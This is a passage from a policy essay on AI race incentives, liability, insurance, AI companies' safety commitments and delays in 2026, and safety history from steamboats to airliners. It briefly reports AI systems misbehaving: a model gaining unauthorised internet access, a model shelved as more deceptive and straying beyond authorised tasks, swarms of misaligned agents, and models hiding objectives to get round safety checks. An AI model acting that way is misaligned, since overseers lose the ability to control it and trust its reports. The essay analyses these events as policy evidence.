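Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much racing adds to the danger. The paper models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if the companies race, they get there in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule limited how much computing power all three put into making AI more capable, and the limit was set at the level best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4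 per cent.

In Gan's model, the three companies race because each wants the prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the losses that its speed could inflict on all three. How much of the extra danger comes from each cause depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the extra danger if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent.

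The direction of this result is more convincing than its size, because the figures are less certain than they look. Gan assumed how fast the companies race, then set the importance of the prize high enough to explain that speed. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

The model also shows how little one company can do alone. If a single company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit.

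Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without a rule. They model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

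- If it is low, only racing is stable.
- If it is moderate, the companies may end up either racing or keeping pace with safety research.
- If it is high, only keeping pace is stable.

A company might therefore restrain itself out of self-interest alone, but only once the danger to its own profits is large enough. When a risk is small for the companies but far too large for everybody else, they keep racing. Restraint is easier to sustain if safety research moves faster or if companies care more about future profits.

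Secrecy is dangerous in this model because a company that can develop a system in private for some time can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and so gains more by cheating. This seems to contradict the race between Armstrong's teams, in which knowledge increased the danger, but those teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another. AI companies release new models every few months and watch their rivals closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that rivals can respond seems nearer the truth, and their argument for openness about internal systems is the stronger one.

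Their result still depends on a large enough disaster deterring companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions under which rivals race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A company that expects its rival to go ahead may see little point in waiting, since that would not protect it.

Gan counts only the companies' own losses, and so do Fudenberg and Koh. Even companies that cooperated perfectly, and so faced no pressure from rivals, would therefore choose more risk than society should accept, because a disaster can cost them no more than everything they have.

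### Founders have lives and consciences

Only the very worst AI catastrophes would kill the people who run AI companies, so the objection that fear for their own lives already gives them the strongest possible reason to prevent a catastrophe applies only to those cases. A $5 trillion cyberattack, for example, would ruin Anthropic's shareholders but not kill them.

Even a risk of human extinction gives AI developers less reason to hold back than it seems to. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that a person's own share of the risk can be small compared with their gains. Stopping also removes less of the risk if rivals will continue regardless. Suppose three companies each add 2 percentage points to the chance of extinction. A founder who stops cuts their own chance of dying from 6 to 4 per cent, but gives up a fortune and perhaps a place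 in history. Some would accept that trade, but their own safety is a tiny part of the benefit, since the same decision would save 160 million lives on average.

Founders and staff do care about other people, as Askell and colleagues emphasise. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies which count some of society's losses as their own would find it easier to slow down. But good intentions can make a race worse. Trout observes that leaders of AI companies seem to believe that whoever wins will help decide humanity's future. A founder who believes this, and thinks a rival is careless or malicious, has an unselfish reason to hurry, which corresponds to a high *e* in the race model.

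*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing benefits even those who race. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers expect, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The second point is persuasive, since each company justifies its speed by pointing to the speed of the others.

Being first may also be worth less than it seems. If so, the prize in Gan's model is too large, and correcting it would remove much of the racing. A company that is far ahead also has less reason to trade safety for speed. In the race model, even a company bitterly hostile to its rivals would choose high safety if its lead were large enough. But the leading companies are currently only months apart, and none can be sure what the others haven't disclosed.

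### What insurers will carry

In principle, insurance could overcome the bankruptcy limit, because the insurer would pay what the company could not. But a company that might go bankrupt has little reason to buy such insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought full cover against a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

Insurers can also cover only limited losses, and nuclear power is the best precedent. In the 1950s American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because they could not insure them fully. Private insurers together offered $60 million of cover per reactor. A government study in 1957 estimated the worst-case property damage from an accident at $7 billion, so private insurance would have covered less than 1 per cent of it. That year Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act, which provided up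 to $500 million of government money on top of the private insurance and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

The cap got reactors built, but it had the same effect on incentives as bankruptcy, because an operator did not pay for damage beyond $560 million. Congress later changed the system so that after a serious accident at one reactor, the operators of all the others have to contribute. This gives each operator a financial reason to care whether the others are safe.

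Insurers now treat AI with similar caution. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers, published forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A filed exclusion does not automatically apply to every policy, and many existing policies still cover AI because insurers wrote them without considering it.

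Specialist insurers do sell AI cover, but usually no more than $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million, which would cover less than 0.01 per cent of the losses from the cyberattack Ball describes. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds.

The size of a single loss is only part of the insurers' difficulty. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. But they can't price a fault in one widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Insurance works by pooling risks that don't all come true together, and customers who depend on the same few models can all have losses at the same time. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* adds that insurers set prices from past losses, and no extreme AI catastrophe has happened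 yet.

Private markets will therefore insure ordinary AI accidents but leave most of the catastrophic risk with the public. Insurers avoid risks they can't measure, whether large or small, so their reluctance to cover catastrophic risk doesn't show that they expect a catastrophe.

### Making companies pay more, or earlier

Changing the liability rule could make some companies spend much more on safety. The examples so far have assumed strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose the law requires the $16.1 billion of safety spending that is best for society. A company worth $2 trillion can comply for $16.1 billion. If it doesn't comply, its expected loss is at least $16.9 billion, which is $6.9 billion of safety spending plus $10 billion for a 0.5 per cent chance of losing everything.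 So it complies, and spends more than twice as much as it would under strict liability, but the trillion-dollar company still spends nothing.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, also favours a negligence standard for AI models, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that AI brings to others. But a court that applies it has to decide how much care was enough, which is very hard with AI because even the developers can't reliably tell how well aligned their systems are.

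Weil proposes making companies pay some of the money early, while they still exist and can change course. When an AI system causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could award punitive damages for the risk on top of compensation for the harm. This works only if smaller accidents of the same kind come before a catastrophe and reach court. People who want to fix problems as they appear also count on smaller accidents coming first.

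Another proposal, published on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), is for AI companies to share liability. If three companies were each worth a trillion dollars and covered one another's unpaid damages, $3 trillion would be at stake in any disaster instead of $1 trillion. The company that caused it would still lose only its own trillion, but its rivals would have a strong reason to monitor it. American nuclear reactor operators already have a similar arrangement.

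AI companies care enough about liability to lobby over it. X-Risk Daily (2026) reported that in May 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for an Illinois bill that would have given AI companies broad protection from lawsuits, and backed compulsory outside safety audits instead.

Governments could also make insurance compulsory, but the extra money alone would hardly matter to the biggest companies. Trout estimates that private insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Adding this to the trillion-dollar company's stake raises the amount it is best off spending on safety from nothing to only $0.2 billion.

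The greater benefit would come from the insurer's inspections. American car insurers have funded crash tests that have influenced car design for decades. Trout would like a single specialist insurer, ideally owned jointly by the AI companies, to cover catastrophes and require minimum precautions. That might stop companies from skipping those precautions to keep up with one another. But *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can see how careful their customers are, and tends to reduce it when they can't. A badly informed insurer would leave an AI company less careful than before, because somebody else would be paying for its accidents.

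*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure the risks no private insurer will take and charge AI developers a fee based on their risk. If the trillion-dollar company spent nothing on safety, it would owe $40 billion, which is the 1 per cent chance of a disaster multiplied by the $4 trillion it could not pay. If it spent $16.1 billion on safety, the fee would fall to $8 billion. Under this scheme the company would face the whole cost of the risk and choose the right amount of safety, even if no disaster ever happened. The scheme depends on an accurate estimate of the risk, which Trout would get by surveying experts, including people at the companies, with a method that rewards honest answers. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe currently range from almost zero to almost certain, so the fee could be off by a factor of a hundred.

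Regulation need not rely on anyone paying for harm afterwards, because a regulator can require precautions or forbid a system in advance. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) objects to one popular version, in which licensed private firms verify that AI systems are safe, because AI companies would pay their own verifiers, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. Stout would focus instead on particular dangerous abilities and who can use them. That approach makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment, where the danger comes from the system itself.

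Governments also bear only part of the cost. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh explained that a government is likely to spend too little on preventing extinction because most of the benefit goes to people in other countries and future generations, who cannot vote in its elections.

The effect of regulation also depends on what a government regulates. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. In the same model, requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. The common limit on capability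 research would cut it to 4 per cent, but it would have to apply to every company in the race, including foreign ones.

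## What AI companies have done when safety cost them time

The companies in Gan's model keep racing unless a rule slows all of them together. Real AI companies have promised to stop under certain conditions, and in the autumn of 2026 two of them delayed work for safety reasons. How these companies have acted helps show whether the models are accurate and whether the companies keep their promises.

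### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary promises it hoped rivals would match. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do, and each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to stop training stronger models until the safeguards caught up. The company hoped this rule would give it a commercial reason to do the safety work.

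On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew that promise. The table compares the 2023 announcement with the 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Date | When Anthropic would pause | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If its safeguards fell behind its models | The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" |
| May 2025 | If a model in training needed stronger security than the company had | "we will pause training" |
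| February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals could show that their own models were safe and it could not | On the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| July 2026 | As in February, with the option of pausing in other cases | "we would strongly consider pausing" |

Competition was the main reason for the change. Anthropic argued in the new policy that the danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if one company paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive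 told TIME that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post on the same day. Its tests often did not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly. And a company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards on its own, such as security good enough to keep out the world's most capable intelligence agencies.

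A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that this made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle, though many people read them as binding and Anthropic did not correct them. They see the main change as one of starting point: Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might relax if rivals had weaker ones, and now starts from weaker safeguards that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

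Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather a company admitted its limits than maintained a promise it would not honour. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

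On 10 February, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace a junior researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out, and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". If the model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to show how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. The rewrite removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The new policy requires regular risk reports on its models, so the company now has to explain why it is continuing in circumstances where it once said it would stop.

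Something similar had happened a year earlier. In 2023 Anthropic promised to write the safeguards for its fourth safety level before any model reached the third. It dropped a closely related commitment in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept its 2023 promise. That month Anthropic also narrowed the third-level security standard to exclude theft by staff with access to the systems that run its models. The fourth level was still largely undefined when Anthropic rewrote the policy.

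Many outsiders concluded from Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy that the company had broken its word, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That is fair about the promise to pause, but the policy did change what the company did when the burden was moderate. To meet the third-level standard, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it kept them after the rewrite. It says the burden was reasonable, and that it could not expect the same of the higher levels.

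### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, made allowance for competition earlier. Since April 2025, it has let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

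Those are real limits, and Anthropic's footnote had fewer of them. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful company would influence the standards of all the others. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, and worry that some will treat Anthropic's rewrite of its own as an excuse to weaken theirs.

Both clauses assume that one more unsafe model adds little danger once a rival has released one. This is plausible for misuse, because a terrorist whom one chatbot refuses to help can use the rival's instead. It is much less plausible for misalignment, because a second misaligned system can cause accidents of its own, and the existence of the first does not make them less harmful.

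### The delays of autumn 2026

The promises so far concerned pauses that might become necessary. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic actually delayed things.

| Company | What it put off | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and testing its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; a later model came out in November | The model fell short in alignment tests |
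| Anthropic | Training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To meet a higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Using each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | An experiment in limiting the speed of progress |

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) has the most detail on GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which by its own account did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Holding back the worse model delayed OpenAI by perhaps a month, and the replacement was roughly as well aligned as the model customers already had.

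OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

Anthropic's delays followed *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which warned in September that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make the risks of AI worse. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now: AI had been improving much faster since the summer, largely because it was helping to build its own successors, and the breach at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do if it were more capable. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little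 sense because researchers could have learned so little from the models of the time, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed itself to only one of the essay's three steps, giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The other two, limits on the rate of progress among democratic countries and then worldwide, depended on other companies and governments. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay appeared.

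In November Anthropic went further and, acting alone, paused pretraining for six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment, and better protection against theft of the model, than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said the company would wait longer if it needed to. Anthropic has also paused some launches.

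The AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because only pretraining stopped. Researchers kept looking for better methods, and pretraining is just one of the ways models improve. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

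Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, so both can be right. Six weeks is a long time for a team that has to secure and align one model. It may also be a real commercial sacrifice, since it is nearly half of a three-month lead. But most of that delay gives the rest of the world no extra time.

It is hard to check whether a company really lost time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the pause on the later stages of training anyway. Another thought a fake pause was unlikely, because the announcement was so public that someone inside the company would expose it. Anthropic has channels for anonymous complaints about breaches of its safety policy and has promised not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns, but the second reader's argument still depends on employees believing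 they can speak up.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both the company's and the researchers' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says that an investigation found the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open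 disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the investigation. A company has good reason to guard information about its models, which rivals and foreign governments would like to steal, and a researcher can break a sensible rule with good intentions. But the effect on colleagues may not depend on who was right. An evaluator such as METR learns a great deal from the people who work on a model, and those people now have to consider whether a conversation could get them in trouble. This also makes OpenAI's delays harder to interpret, because outsiders rely mostly on OpenAI for information about the problems that led to them.

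### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic made the prospectus for its stock-market listing public on 26 October 2026. A company has to be more careful about what it says in a prospectus than in an essay. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages on risk in the 335-page document. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

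*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also warned that a misaligned Claude could undermine the safety research that Claude increasingly performs. The company said its ability to measure alignment "may decline" because models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives.

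*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes a draft of the filing that Reuters saw in September. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Safety competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Revenue depends on new models, and staying at the frontier partly requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

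In the same filing, Anthropic wrote that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. This is the market case for alignment, but Anthropic presented it as a belief, without clear evidence. A company with clear evidence that safety is profitable would have good reason to show it to prospective investors. However, lawyers encourage caution in a prospectus, so the lack of such evidence there isn't conclusive.

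Very little of this obliges Anthropic to act. Listing a risk warns investors about it and helps protect the company if they later complain that it hid the danger. The warning that safety measures may fall behind does not require Anthropic to stop if that happens.

Anthropic's legal form imposes a somewhat stronger duty. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). This gives the directors a defence if they delay a profitable model, but it doesn't specify when they must delay one. Under Delaware corporation law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike that balance, so people who only bear the risk cannot.

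Anthropic's contracts constrain it more. Fortune reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A company with such commitments can sustain a six-week delay far more easily than a two-year one.

### Why they slowed down

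OpenAI's decisions are the best evidence that incentives can work. It paused after a model reached the internet, when earlier breaches had already drawn governments' attention. It also shelved a product that customers might have caught deceiving them. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same in both cases. But OpenAI could already see these faults, and people who trust the market need incentives to work for hidden faults too.

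Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain by profit. In September, analysts predicted that no leading company would slow down if that might help its rivals, but Anthropic did so two months later. Its leaders seem to have accepted the lost time even though neither customers nor regulators had demanded it.

AI companies may recover some of what they lose by putting safety first. Amodei says Anthropic's safety practices help it to recruit. He asks people who accept a job because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, a reputation for taking care is worth money when skilled staff are scarce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some recruits name the practice because they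 think Anthropic wants to hear it, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to make faster progress as well as improve safety, which does more harm than good if its own safety standards are inadequate.

The company may also have lost less ground to its rivals than it seemed. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, and suspected that Chinese companies were falling behind.

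The record best fits the view that companies make sacrifices for safety when those sacrifices are small. None of the delays in 2026 has yet made a company give up its place at the frontier. Anthropic made the one promise that could have led to a long pause, and withdrew it before it had to decide whether to pause. This doesn't prove that Amodei would refuse a larger sacrifice, since he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he decides whether that condition holds, and the company no longer promises to stop in the less extreme case where its safeguards have fallen behind and its rivals carry on.

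A company can reasonably argue against promising to stop alone, because stopping could let a more careless rival build powerful AI first. But each company can say this about the other, so both will keep building, even though they can't both be the more careful one.

That is a reason to want rules that bind every company, and the companies now ask for them. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that third parties should probably decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a federal law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and controls on the pace of frontier development. He wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he rejects the idea that liability alone can make AI safe. He also says that companies would find some kinds of coordination legally difficult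 without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. OpenAI has also asked for limits.

These requests are evidence against leaving alignment to the market, because they come from people who know the commercial pressures well and would profit if the market were enough. But a company gives up little by asking for a law until one passes. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was campaigning for regulation less energetically than its own reasoning required. Anthropic's proposals have become much more specific since then. If legislators draft a limit that would delay one of the companies' own models by a year, that will be a harder test of their support for regulation.

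## Steamboats, leaded petrol, aircraft and software: safety left for later

Like AI companies, American steamboat owners asked for a law after years of competing without one. In the 1850s they wanted Congress to license engineers and change how the government inspected boilers, which had been exploding for more than three decades. Leaded petrol, airliners and computer software also went into use before anybody had made them safe. Some of these technologies improved enormously, while leaded petrol did harm for most of a century. These differences help show when it is reasonable to leave safety for later.

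### Steamboat boilers

James Watt built low-pressure steam engines and opposed higher pressure because boilers might explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and economical. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson tells this history in a paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). The danger was known from the start, but nobody was responsible for weighing it against the benefits, so engine builders and boat owners decided for themselves.

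The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers added safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Crews could get more work out of an engine by overriding these devices. The engineers also didn't understand what went on inside a boiler.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept the fire going to save time. The water level fell, and the bare metal overheated and weakened. Crews knew that low water was dangerous, but not why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. Researchers at the Franklin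 Institute in Philadelphia disproved this in the 1830s with federal money, and blew up boilers in a quarry to study them. The institute printed 500 copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, three months after an explosion killed 151 people near Cincinnati. Owners paid inspectors $5 per inspection, and the law did not say what to look for, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, so in a lawsuit such as *Porée v. Cannon*, the owner had to prove that nobody had been careless. But few victims sued, partly because many owners were too poor to pay damages. Shavell later analysed this limit on liability.

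Seven steamboat explosions then killed more than 700 people in eight months, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry. In August 1852, after 36 years of deaths, the US Congress passed a much stronger law. Under it, federal inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and could license engineers. A passenger boat could not get its papers until it complied.

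Much of this could have happened earlier. Around 1817, a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and fitting a second safety valve, locked to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, and the 1852 law required both measures. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, attributes the delay in Congress to opposition from owners, disagreement about what caused explosions, and doubts about the government's power over private property.

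In a 1966 article, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, the historian John G. Burke described this as a failure of self-regulation. Langlois and colleagues object that boats were already becoming safer per passenger-mile. Their yearly figures for the western rivers, when added up, partly support both sides.

| Period | Deaths per year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 18 | 196 |
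| 1847–51 | 163 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 72 | 28 |

In the two decades before the 1852 steamboat law, the risk per mile fell by almost half, but traffic grew about 17-fold, so annual deaths rose ninefold. After the law, the risk fell by nearly three quarters. Langlois and colleagues estimate that without it there would have been more than twice as many explosions between 1853 and 1860. They find no measurable effect from the 1838 law, and suggest that the government's research on boilers may have saved more lives than its rules.

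The 1852 law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, which continued to explode. Britain enforced high standards for boilers in the late nineteenth century, and by 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people a year there, compared with 383 in the United States.

### Leaded petrol

Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous when chemists at General Motors (GM) found in 1922 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, allowing more powerful cars. That October, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about this, they replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect. The historians Rosner and Markowitz found this exchange in government archives (*A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985).

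GM and its partners decided to go ahead, and leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. GM funded a study of the risk by the Bureau of Mines, a federal agency. A later contract let the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, veto publication of the results. In October 1924, five of the 49 people working on the process at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died and 35 fell seriously ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. The next day's headlines reported that the Bureau of Mines had found no danger to the public.

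The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales. The dispute was largely about the burden of proof. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson wanted the companies to prove the additive was harmless before they sold it widely. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everybody would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. An Ethyl representative called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Most of the public health experts thought a ban would be unfair without definite proof of harm.

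A committee of scientists then had about seven months to examine 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. In their *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (1926), Howell, Chesney and colleagues advised the Surgeon General on the danger to the public. Rosner and Markowitz report that the committee found no good grounds for a ban but warned that slow damage might appear once many more people used the fuel, and urged the government to keep studying it. The government never did so. Ethyl paid for the later research, and its scientists reported no evidence of a hazard.

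Safety was deferred on a sensible condition that nobody kept. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, writes that about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that over 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as small children. They calculate that Americans lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 per person across the whole population and 5.9 among people born between 1966 and 1970. These figures include lead from paint and other sources, but petrol was the main source of exposure for most of the period. For the years before 1976, the researchers had to estimate children's blood levels from sales of leaded petrol.

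Lead was finally removed from petrol partly because it ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes. GM agreed to fit converters in 1970 to head off a threatened law against its engines, according to a timeline in The Nation. To protect the converters, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required in January 1973 that an unleaded grade be generally available by mid-1974. That November it ordered cuts of 60 to 65 per cent in the average lead content of petrol to protect public health. EPA (1973) put the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

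The industry fought the health rule in court. The first panel of judges sided with the companies (ELR, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, 1976), but the full court upheld the rule. The EPA had acted before the science was settled. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* reports that no convincing evidence showed that fairly low levels of lead reduced IQ until 1979. If the agency had waited for the proof that most experts wanted in 1925, many more children would have breathed the lead.

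By the time the United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles in 1996, lead levels in children's blood had fallen by 70 per cent (EPA, 1996). In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, and Algeria became the last to stop in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

### Airliners

Early aircraft were obviously dangerous, and manufacturers asked for federal rules because they thought people would not fly without them. The Air Commerce Act of 1926, passed when regular passenger flights had barely begun, made the US government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Airlines and manufacturers still decided what to build and fly, but the government could stop them.

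The first jet airliner, the British Comet, shows how aircraft design was corrected after fatal accidents. It entered service in 1952, and two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing 56 people. Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, simulating thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. The cause was metal fatigue, which had weakened the cabin much sooner than its designers expected. Rival manufacturers learned from the findings, and a redesigned Comet was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by 1958.

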